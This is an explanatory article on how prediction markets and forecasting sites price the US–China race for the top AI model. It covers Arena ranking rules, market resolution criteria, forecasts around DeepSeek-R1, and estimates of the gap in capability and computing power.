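# What prediction markets and forecasters say about which country leads AI

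## How a question about who leads in AI is written and settled

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish probabilities for future events. Most of their questions concern elections, sport or the economy, but since 2024 several have also put odds on the contest between American and Chinese companies to build the best AI model. The main American companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic (Claude) and Meta. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi). All of them build large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

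Each forecasting question about which country will lead in AI comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding afterwards whether the answer is Yes or No. Two questions with nearly the same title can have quite different rules, and then their probabilities are not comparable.

### From a price to a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a Yes share in "a Chinese model will come first this year" costs 14 cents and pays one dollar. A trader who puts the chance at 20% values the share at 20 cents and buys it. A trader who puts the chance at 10% would rather buy a No share, which costs 86 cents and which they value at 90 cents. The price moves until neither side expects much profit from trading, so a price of 14 cents implies a probability of about 14%. This estimate is rough because fees cancel out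 small profits and a bet on December ties up money for months.

Polymarket and Kalshi both work this way with real money. Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange, while Polymarket's traders pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms of its general contract on which organisation has the top-ranked model, sets the payout for a winning share at one dollar and the smallest price step at one cent. A Kalshi price therefore cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Manifold works the same way but uses play money, so traders who forecast badly lose only their standing on the site.

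On forecasting platforms, people enter a probability instead of placing a bet, and they can revise it when they like. These platforms include Metaculus, Good Judgment Open (which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American policy institute RAND. Each site combines the entries into one crowd forecast. Forecasters compete on accuracy, often measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 14% scores about 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.74 if it does. A rich and confident trader can move a market price a long way, but wealth gives forecasters no extra influence on these platforms.

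### How the Arena ranks models

The Polymarket and Kalshi questions on China all take their answer from one website, the Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena or LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set out how the site turns these votes into a ranking. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired contests, which gives every AI model a single strength number. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the scale of chess ratings (Elo ratings), which the leaderboard follows, the formula is

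$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. A 200-point lead gives 76%, the example in notes from the University at Buffalo. A 30-point lead gives about 54%, so voters would still prefer the weaker model 46 times in 100.

Gaps at the top are usually smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists two Google models first and second in the rankings for 9 to 15 November 2026, with 1526 and 1522 points. A four-point lead amounts to winning 50.6% of votes. The margins of error were ten points for the first model and five for the second, and IT之家 treated them as level.

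Chiang and colleagues addressed this problem by ranking each model according to how many others had a margin of error wholly above its own, plus one. Models with overlapping margins could share first place. Arena now gives each model a unique rank based on its score alone and shows the overlap beside it as a "rank spread". The change matters a good deal to anyone betting on first place. In the scores IT之家 listed for 23 to 29 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first by seven points. Under the older method, four models would have shared first place, three from Google and one from Meta.

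The leaderboard also has a setting for style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting. People tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points, whatever the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, explains the correction. Alongside the strength of each model, the regression gets extra terms for the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The difference in length, for instance, enters as

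$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so that 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for a lot against a 20-token answer and for little against a 500-token one. Length turned out to have by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. With the correction on, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

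The top place overall did not change in that test, but the setting can affect it too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's paper on its R1 model, reports that R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025 with style control on. A question that used that setting and counted a tie for first would have resolved Yes that day.

### Three sets of rules

None of the main market questions had exactly those rules. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the full text of Polymarket's 2026 question on whether a Chinese company will have the best model by December 31, along with an earlier version for 2025. Polymarket reused the earlier text in 2026 for a question with a June deadline, which is preserved on Accrue's page *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, gives Kalshi's 2026 rules on its page *Will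 a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*.

| | Polymarket, 2026 | Polymarket, earlier wording | Kalshi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When first place counts | Any point up to 31 December 2026 | "By" the closing date | Any time before 1 January 2027 |
| Measure | Arena score, text, overall | Arena score | Arena "Rank metric" |
| Tie with an American model | No | Yes | No |
| Style control | Off | No setting given | Off |
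| Who counts as Chinese | Eleven named companies, plus a test of headquarters and ownership | "Owned by a Chinese company" | "A Chinese LLM", with no definition |

The rules differ most plainly on ties. Polymarket went from accepting a tie to requiring a strictly higher score than every other model. Read literally, the new rule would resolve the market to No even if two Chinese companies tied for first, which Kalshi expressly counts as Yes.

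A larger difference is in what Kalshi means by "Rank". The 2025 version of its question, as Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* reproduces it, referred to "Rank (UB)", the older rank that allowed for overlapping margins of error. To be alone in first place on that measure, a Chinese model would have needed a margin of error entirely above every rival's, which at the November 2026 margins means a lead of roughly ten to twenty points. The 2026 text refers only to "the Rank metric". If that now means the unique rank, any lead is enough, and Kalshi's question has become much easier to satisfy and much closer to Polymarket's.

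Kalshi's instruction to tick "Remove Style Control" implies that visitors first see the table adjusted for style. Polymarket's earlier wording therefore left room for dispute over which table counted, but the 2026 wording settles this.

The definition of a Chinese company can affect how a question settles when an American company builds on a Chinese model. The American company Abacus.AI made Smaug-Agentic by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August 2026 it ranked fifth on a coding test, four places above Kimi K3, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If such a model had topped the Arena, Polymarket's ownership rule would have pointed to No, but traders could have argued either way under Kalshi's phrase "a Chinese LLM".

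### Any moment, or one day

In all three questions, first place at any time before the deadline counts, which is easier to achieve than first place on a given day. Suppose a Chinese model has a 2% chance of leading in each month of the year. If the months were independent, the chance of leading in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. But a company that leads in one month usually still leads in the next. In the extreme case where whoever leads in January leads all year, the chance is only 2%. Comparing a yearly price with a monthly one therefore requires an estimate of how often the lead changes.

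In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 51% chance of ranking first at some point in 2026, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*. Polymarket's traders gave it about a 3% chance of having the best model at the end of June. If OpenAI had an independent 3% chance at each of the seven month-ends left in the year, its chance of leading at one or more of them would be only 19%. The exchanges have different traders and rules, but the most likely reason for the remaining difference is that people expected OpenAI to release a stronger model later in the year.

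An any-moment rule also rewards luck, since one lucky week is enough for the question to resolve Yes. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the Arena in the week of 27 July 2026, IT之家 reported it in fifth place with 1496 points, 13 behind the leader. By late November, after some 41,000 votes, its score had fallen to 1484. Changes in the field may explain part of that fall, since the model that led in July also lost five points, but early scores rest on fewer votes and swing more widely.

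Questions about a single date avoid this. Accrue's *Best Chinese AI Company end of June?*, another Polymarket question, was to be settled by one check of the table at noon Eastern time on 30 June. Kalshi's general top-model contract is in between, with a check at 10 a.m. every day. Some forecasting questions are about placing near the top rather than first, such as RAND's question on the top three.

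### A title that misleads

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* uses a loose term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, artificial general intelligence. The market resolves Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, even if both do so on the same day, and No if neither does, so despite its title it doesn't measure which country is ahead.

In May 2026 the market put the chance that anyone in China or the United States would make the announcement at 60%, with a disputed claim being enough to count. This figure gives no evidence about which country leads, because it would be the same whether everyone was certain that China would be first or certain that the United States would. Only three people had traded in the market, using play money that Manifold gives out free, 1,000 units to each new user.

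### Is the Arena a good measure of leadership?

On 13 October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). OpenAI's models led hard mathematics tests at the time, but the traders were betting on votes in the Arena, which reflect ordinary use. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, the average prompt was about 95 tokens long and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. Few visitors bring a research problem, and fewer could check the proof. English made up 77% of those early conversations and Chinese 5%, which makes them an awkward sample for comparing the United States and China.

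Companies rank differently on other lists. In late November 2026 Google led the Arena's text ranking, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. On the Arena's ranking for building web pages, Anthropic led and OpenAI had four of the top ten. Anthropic also led the Arena's ranking for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks by themselves. Kalshi has a market on LiveBench, a test with objectively checkable answers. In August 2026 Anthropic was first on LiveBench's coding list, OpenAI had four of the top six places, and Google's best model was 16th.

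An American company was first on all four lists, so the choice of test mattered less for a question about countries than for one about companies. The choice did affect how far behind China ranked. In late November the best Chinese model was 22nd for text, 18th for agents and 9th for web pages.

Companies can also try to raise their Arena scores directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the site for letting some companies test models privately without disclosing it, for giving companies unequal access to its data, and for the resulting overfitting, in which a model gets better at winning votes without getting better in general. Private testing inflates scores because a company that tries ten versions and publishes only the best is selecting partly for luck. Under a policy of April 2026, Arena requires a company to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the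 one it will publish, and removes the model if it is not publicly available within two weeks. This prevents a company from winning with a model nobody else can use, but it doesn't stop the company from testing several versions first.

Even so, it is hard to name a better source for settling a market than this table. It is public and changes from week to week, and anyone can see which score is higher when a question closes. The AGI question is harder to settle because even the definition is disputed. Voters cannot favour a company by reputation, because they do not know whose answer they are reading. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that a large and changing public judges the same models over many months. The questions on a fixed exam, by contrast, can leak into training data. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert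 raters, but they checked this in early 2024, when models were far weaker and a layperson was more likely to spot the wrong answer.

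## Forecasts before and after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before answering. On several mathematics and coding tests, it did about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

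Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large models, fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release. R1 had not changed in that week, though DeepSeek's free app had climbed to the top of Apple's American app store. Investors had begun to doubt that AI companies would keep buying so many chips, after reports that DeepSeek trained its models cheaply. Nvidia's share price could fall because of that doubt even if no investor believed China had taken the lead. Most of the forecasts concerned the Arena, where R1 already had its ranking four days before the crash.

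### The question that R1 answered

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024) opened on 7 October and would resolve Yes if a model from a Chinese organisation ranked first, second or third on the Arena's overall list within a year. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half mainland-owned. The rules did not exclude shared ranks, so this was a much lower bar than sole first place.

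The crowd forecast is available for only three dates. *Forecasted Questions* (2024), a participant's page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, shows the crowd at 24% on 22 November, down four points since 31 October, which implies 28% on that date. On 23 January 2025, R1 appeared on the Arena in third place. The question closed that day and resolved Yes, with the crowd at 30%.

The rise from 24% to 30% can't be attributed to R1, which had been out for only three days when the question closed. The 30% probably reflects, in large part, opinions from before the release. Over the life of the question, 88 people made 231 forecasts, or about two a day. At that pace only about six would have come in after the release, though there may have been more, since news brings forecasters back to a question. DeepSeek had also released V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December, and that alone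 could have changed forecasters' minds.

About a quarter of events forecast at 24% should happen, so this outcome alone doesn't show that the crowd was wrong. The speed was more surprising. If the forecasters of 22 November had spread their 24% evenly over the remaining months, they would have given a Chinese model only a 4% or 5% chance of reaching the top three by 23 January.

### First place, and the level of o3

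Traders thought a Chinese model much less likely to rank first, at least in the short run. Mousterou (2025), in a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported Polymarket's prices on 3 January for the top model at the end of that month. Google's Gemini stood at 83%, ChatGPT at 13%, Claude at 2% and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 1%. Companies not listed separately, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Beijing start-up 01.AI, shared 2%, so traders gave all the Chinese laboratories together roughly 2% at most. Mousterou objected that the prices leaned towards the established American companies and thought the Chinese ones "probably the future AI leaders". The contract had only four weeks to run, so the traders and Mousterou could both be right.

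On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced scores for o3, the successor to o1, but did not yet release the model. In a small play-money market on Manifold, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance…*, traders bet on whether a major Chinese developer would report a score at least equal to o3's on any one of six tests by February 2025. In a copy of the market from 8 January or slightly earlier, the probability was 20%. One trader argued that DeepSeek had already shown it could train a reasoning model, with a preview of R1 in November, and now had a far stronger base model to start from, which scored 48.4% on one coding test, compared with 17.8% for the previous one. The trader thought o3's level was plausible but the deadline was tight.

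Then the R1 paper came out, and a trader set its results beside the targets.

| Test | R1 | o3, the target |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2727 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 87.7% |

R1 had no reported score on the other two tests. Shortly before the market closed on 2 February, the price on Manifold was 2%. Much of that fall came from the approaching deadline, since a developer with a few days left has less chance than one with a month. But the paper also ruled out the most likely way for the market to resolve Yes, because R1 was the model that might have matched o3 and it fell well short on every test where the two could be compared. The market had only 21 traders, but it is one of the few with prices from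 both before and after the release.

A longer bet on o3's level ran through all of 2025. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math…* required a Chinese model to score above 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and required Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, to verify the result. The price was 23% in July and 15% in December. It reflected both the chance that a Chinese model would be good enough and the chance that Epoch would verify its score. In comments from around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration, one trader offered to buy Yes at up to 46% and thought it very likely that a capable Chinese model would exist before 2026, but was unsure how its maker would deal with Epoch. Another expected Epoch to withhold its problems from Chinese companies altogether.

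### After the release: close behind the leaders

Polymarket opened several questions about DeepSeek after R1's release, and two of them show fairly precisely how it compared with OpenAI. One would pay out if a DeepSeek model scored higher on the Arena than every OpenAI model at any point by 28 February 2025. The other would pay out if o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January, scored higher than every DeepSeek model by the same date. Struct lists 650 traders in the first market, and the last trades it lists in both markets priced No at 99.9 cents. So that winter, DeepSeek's best model scored no higher than OpenAI's best and no lower than o3-mini.

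Two more questions were about first place outright. A DeepSeek model had to have the highest Arena score at some point from 23 January onward, before April in one question and before July in the other. Both excluded style control, so R1's shared first place on the style-adjusted table on 24 January did not count. Trading volume was $88,000 on the April question and $90,000 on the July one, according to Struct. Again, only the closing trades survive, at 99.9 cents for No, so they show how the bets ended but not what traders believed in the last week of January, when the answer was least obvious.

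Polyguana, an independent archive of Polymarket, has prices from about three days after Nvidia's shares fell. Its page *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?* begins around 30 January with DeepSeek at 5%, and the companion page, *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?*, begins with OpenAI at 20%. People staked about $700,000 on the DeepSeek outcome alone.

The archive holds only a few prices for each company, so DeepSeek's may have gone higher or lower in between. A day before settlement, DeepSeek was at 0.2%, while OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4.5, was still at 15.5%. Neither won, because xAI, which had released Grok 3 in the middle of the month, ranked first on settlement day.

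One Metaculus forecast looks far more favourable to China. In Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI…* (2025), 32 forecasters gave a crowd forecast of 26.1% that a Chinese model would outscore every OpenAI model at the end of March. This was easier than taking first place, because the Chinese model didn't also have to beat Google and xAI. The model could also come from any Chinese company, whereas Polymarket's comparison with OpenAI had been about DeepSeek alone. The question opened and closed on 12 March, so it has no price history, and the gap between its 26.1% and Polymarket's 5% doesn't show that opinion rose in between. The question resolved No.

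### Did opinion move?

Measuring R1's effect properly requires a single question that was open before 20 January 2025 and stayed open afterwards. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first…* (2024) met this requirement. It opened on 6 December 2024, with OpenAI in the lead, and concerned the ranking on 14 November 2025. In mid-April 2025 the crowd gave OpenAI a 38% chance, Google 29%, xAI 14% and "Another organization", which covered every Chinese company, 11%. The last figure had barely changed in a month, but no copy of the forecasts from before R1 seems to survive, so whether R1 raised it is unknown.

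Better records survive for Manifold's market *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, which followed Kalshi's rules for the top Arena model, except that a tie would split the payout. One copy dates from 17 January or shortly before, the next from about 3 April, and later ones from July and December.

| Best AI at the end of 2025 | By 17 January | About 3 April | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
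| OpenAI | 60% | 25% | 19% | 12% |
| Google | 16% | 34% | 52% | 82% |
| xAI | 7% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Meta | 2% | 7% | 5% | not listed |
| Everyone else (what remains of 100%) | 8% | 10% | 7% | 2% |

The bottom row is an upper limit on the combined chance that traders gave Chinese companies. It rose from 8% before R1's release to 10% after it, a difference that rounding could produce. Before the release, the only Chinese companies listed separately were SenseTime, at 2%, and 01.AI, at 1.1%. DeepSeek was included in "Other", which stood at 3%. The Chinese share may have risen at the expense of the other companies in the bottom row, but it had little room to rise. The large shift was from OpenAI to Google. In early April, one trader complained that a single strong release had made Google too expensive.

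This market had only 65 people betting play money in January and 100 in April, and a jump in late January could have faded during the eleven weeks between the two readings. It is still the nearest thing to a direct measurement, and it shows no sign of a lasting surge towards China.

Other play-money prices fit less well. In April 2025 Manifold's market *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world* put DeepSeek's chance of leading "by a clear margin" on 1 February 2026 at 11%. A lead of 90 Arena points would be enough for a Yes, though it wasn't strictly required. With a lead that size, voters prefer the leader 63% of the time, which is a very large margin at the top of the Arena. Yet traders on the same site were giving all Chinese companies together no more than about a 10% chance of leading by any margin a month earlier. The two prices can hardly both be right, and the 11% came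 from only ten traders. By August that price had fallen to 5%.

Manifold's forecasts from August have a similar mismatch. On *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena…* (2025), DeepSeek had a 4% chance of being first at the end of the year, and all organizations outside the five American companies, including DeepSeek, had about 9% combined. Another Manifold question, on whether China would have the best model by the end of 2025, was at 19%, and at 17% in a later copy from Manifold. The word "by" may explain part of the difference, if traders took it to include a lead at any time in the year.

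### Why third place says little about first

A forecaster who raised the probability of a Chinese model in the top three to certainty, and the probability of one in first place by only a few points, was being consistent. Any model that takes first place is also in the top three. Write $T$ for a Chinese model reaching the top three within the year and $F$ for one reaching first. Then

$$P(F \mid T) = \frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

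RAND's crowd had $P(T)$ at 24% in November. Suppose one member of that crowd put $P(F)$ at 3%, a number chosen only for illustration. On learning that a Chinese model had made the top three, and nothing else, this person should raise $P(F)$ to 0.03 / 0.24, or 12.5%. That is about a fourfold increase, so R1 was important news for both questions, but $P(F)$ rises by less than 10 points while $P(T)$ rises by 76.

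People learned more than $T$. R1 reached the top three with more than eight months left in RAND's year, which left plenty of time for a better model and is a reason to forecast above 12.5%. But R1 entered in third place and could reach first only if the votes shifted, which is a reason to forecast lower. The extra months made no difference to a contract that expired in February.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a model that Arena voters liked nearly as much as the best American ones, within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. That left open who would lead later, because the Arena compared R1 only with models that were already public. OpenAI had announced o3, with much higher scores, a month before R1 came out, and Google and xAI were about to release new models. To lead on a given day, DeepSeek would have had to beat the best model these companies had released by then,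 and R1's good result in January was only modest evidence that it would.

The strongest reason to raise the odds of a Chinese company taking first place by more was DeepSeek's speed. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Anyone who had believed that Chinese companies were a year or more behind should have revised that belief and raised the chance of a Chinese lead in 2026 or 2027 by more than the chance of one in February 2025. Most of the surviving questions expired within a few months, so their forecasts couldn't show this change.

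## Why forecasters expect the American lead to last or to close

A Chinese company's chance of taking first place depends on how far behind it is. Several groups measure this gap as the number of months it takes the best Chinese model to match the abilities of the best American one. Their figures for 2026 range from about two months to seven.

### Measuring the gap

The longest record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. These findings use scores through December 2025.

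Most newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures don't measure China's position directly, though people often read them that way because the best open-weight models are usually Chinese. The open-weight group includes Amazon's Ergo, which is American, and excludes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model offered only as a service.

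In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. A comparison between countries should stop the count at 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model and the gap was 52 days.

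Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can depend more on the direction of the count than on the date. Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's o3, released 100 days earlier, scored 146.8. Counting back from Qwen3 to o3, as Raschka does, gives a gap of just over three months. Counting forward from o3 until a Chinese model matches it gives more than seven, because Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, the last released in December, also scored below o3. The margins of error for Qwen3 and o3 overlap, so a slightly different set of tests could have removed most of the difference between the two counts.

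The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months that summer for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests understate the gap if makers of open-weight models gain more from tuning to those tests or from leaked questions than makers of closed models do.

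### The argument from computing power

The usual argument for a lasting American lead starts with chips. The United States received 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 and China received about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese factories cannot yet make equivalents in large numbers.

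Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) sets out the argument at length. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better training methods, and American models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic puts the present lead at several months or more, and thinks that stricter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in both policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

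A simple calculation gives a way to check those numbers. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and Chinese companies have $1/r$ as much of it as American ones. They then reach any given level later by

$$12 \times \frac{\log r}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

A constant disadvantage in chips therefore produces a constant delay. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in January 2025 that better methods cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. Multiplying these rates gives a $g$ of about 10. With shares of 72% and 10%, $r$ is 7.2 and the delay is about ten months.

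The measured gap is mostly shorter than that, so Chinese companies have done better than their share of chips would suggest. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with 11 times China's computing power. The same formula turns that ratio into a lead of 12.5 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 100 to one. The formula is crude, since it assumes that both countries use equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into their best models. But it suggests that chips alone would not produce a two-year lead.

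In November 2025, 122 Metaculus forecasters expected 64.4% of the world's AI computing performance to be in the United States on 1 January 2028, with a middle range of 54% to 78%. (The forecast appears beside a related question, will_aldred and elifland's *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (2023).) This supports an American lead in computing but doesn't show how large the lead over China would be. The US would have less than twice China's share if China had all the rest, and more than six times China's share if China had 10%. The forecast also measures where computers are located, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad.

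The other question, Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), was about how long China would take to follow with a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times what GPT-4 took. The median answer was 11.6 months, and half the forecasts lay between 6.6 and 16.1. Only 14 people took part, and the question closed on 2 January 2025, before R1. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed the mark by February 2025, with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Adding the median delay to that date would put China's first such run in early 2026. Epoch's rough estimate for Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, was 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the mark.

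### Following and leading

In his January 2025 essay responding to DeepSeek, Amodei also estimated the gap. He wrote that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older" at a much lower cost, and that costs normally fall by this much over that time. Figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, fit the lower end of his range. On the firm's combined score from four tests, V3 reached 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. Amodei also argued for export controls in the essay, so the same interest applies, but this estimate agrees with Epoch's average.

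Amodei considered R1 a special case. He thought training models to reason was new and cheap enough that several companies could do it well for a while, and he expected this to end once everyone spent more on it. The evidence since then is mixed. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release, as Amodei's argument implies. But on Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, which looks more like steady progress.

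Following is also easier than leading. A company that sees a rival's reasoning model knows that the approach works and can skip many of the experiments that failed. This advantage runs out at the frontier, where there is nobody left to follow. A follower can therefore stay a few months behind for years, and its closeness is not a sign that it will overtake the leader. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that the long-run result depends more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue from AI to pay for the next round of investment.

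### Why the gap might close

Those who expect China to catch up point first to efficiency. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 90 times fewer than xAI used for Grok 3, which came out a month later. The two score almost the same on Epoch's index, 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3. This is partly because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Even so, the comparison shows that the size of a training run can be a poor predictor of the result. Moonshot also moved closer to the frontier without building a new model from the start. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, as Franzen reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

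Open publication also helps Chinese companies. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. Krywko, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), describes this as a way to turn their computing power into an advantage for Moonshot. Chinese laboratories can also build on one another's published work. But American laboratories can read the same papers, so publication helps China's weaker companies catch its stronger ones more than it helps the strongest pass OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic also observes that Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best models from publication.

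Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also shorten the gap a great deal. A company sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of finding out how to produce them. Anthropic holds that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by doing this on a large scale, in breach of American companies' terms. If so, an American laboratory can't lengthen its lead just by moving faster, because Chinese companies can distill each better model too. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a company that wants to get ahead still needs something more, such as its own reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

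Some forecasters extended the trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, used a plot of how far open models trailed closed ones to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind on that date.

### Does the frontier need so much computing?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic itself published the best evidence against a strong form of the computing argument. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the announcement.

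So a company could lead without reaching the mark in the Metaculus question, which its 14 forecasters expected China to reach about a year late. The mark is also not very high. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 25,000 of them would finish a run of that size in about four months. A large Chinese company could plausibly get that much computing power, at home or abroad.

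There are two reasons not to conclude more than this. First, Kaplan said "most", which, as Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread, leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Claude Fable 5.2 has held the record on Epoch's index since November, at 174 points, so the strongest model may be an exception. Second, companies need chips for more than the final training run. They also need them for earlier experiments and for serving customers, and Moonshot's closed subscriptions show that the need for chips to serve customers is a real constraint.

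Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI's ability to better methods, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In May, Anthropic's policy paper had credited most historical gains to the use of more computing power. Both can be right if chips matter mainly because they allow more experiments. In that case, export controls still slow Chinese companies by limiting their search for better methods, but those companies can use methods that leak or are published.

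### Were forecasters confidently wrong about China?

The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accuses the forum's community of systematically underestimating China and never admitting it. Its appendix collects statements by well-known members. In one, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. According to another, China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete over artificial general intelligence.

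Several of the people quoted in the post replied. Leahy said his remark came from a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that he had changed his mind as others joined. A user named garrison said the post had left out context. He had written that a particular American report contained no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and had made clear that he was not claiming there was no such race. He also argued that V3 and R1 had lowered costs without advancing the frontier. Another commenter thought the main predictions had held up, since China did lack computing power and everyone had expected it to be a fast follower. The poster replied that Chinese models now led on many mathematics and coding tests, and took the resistance as proof of the original complaint.

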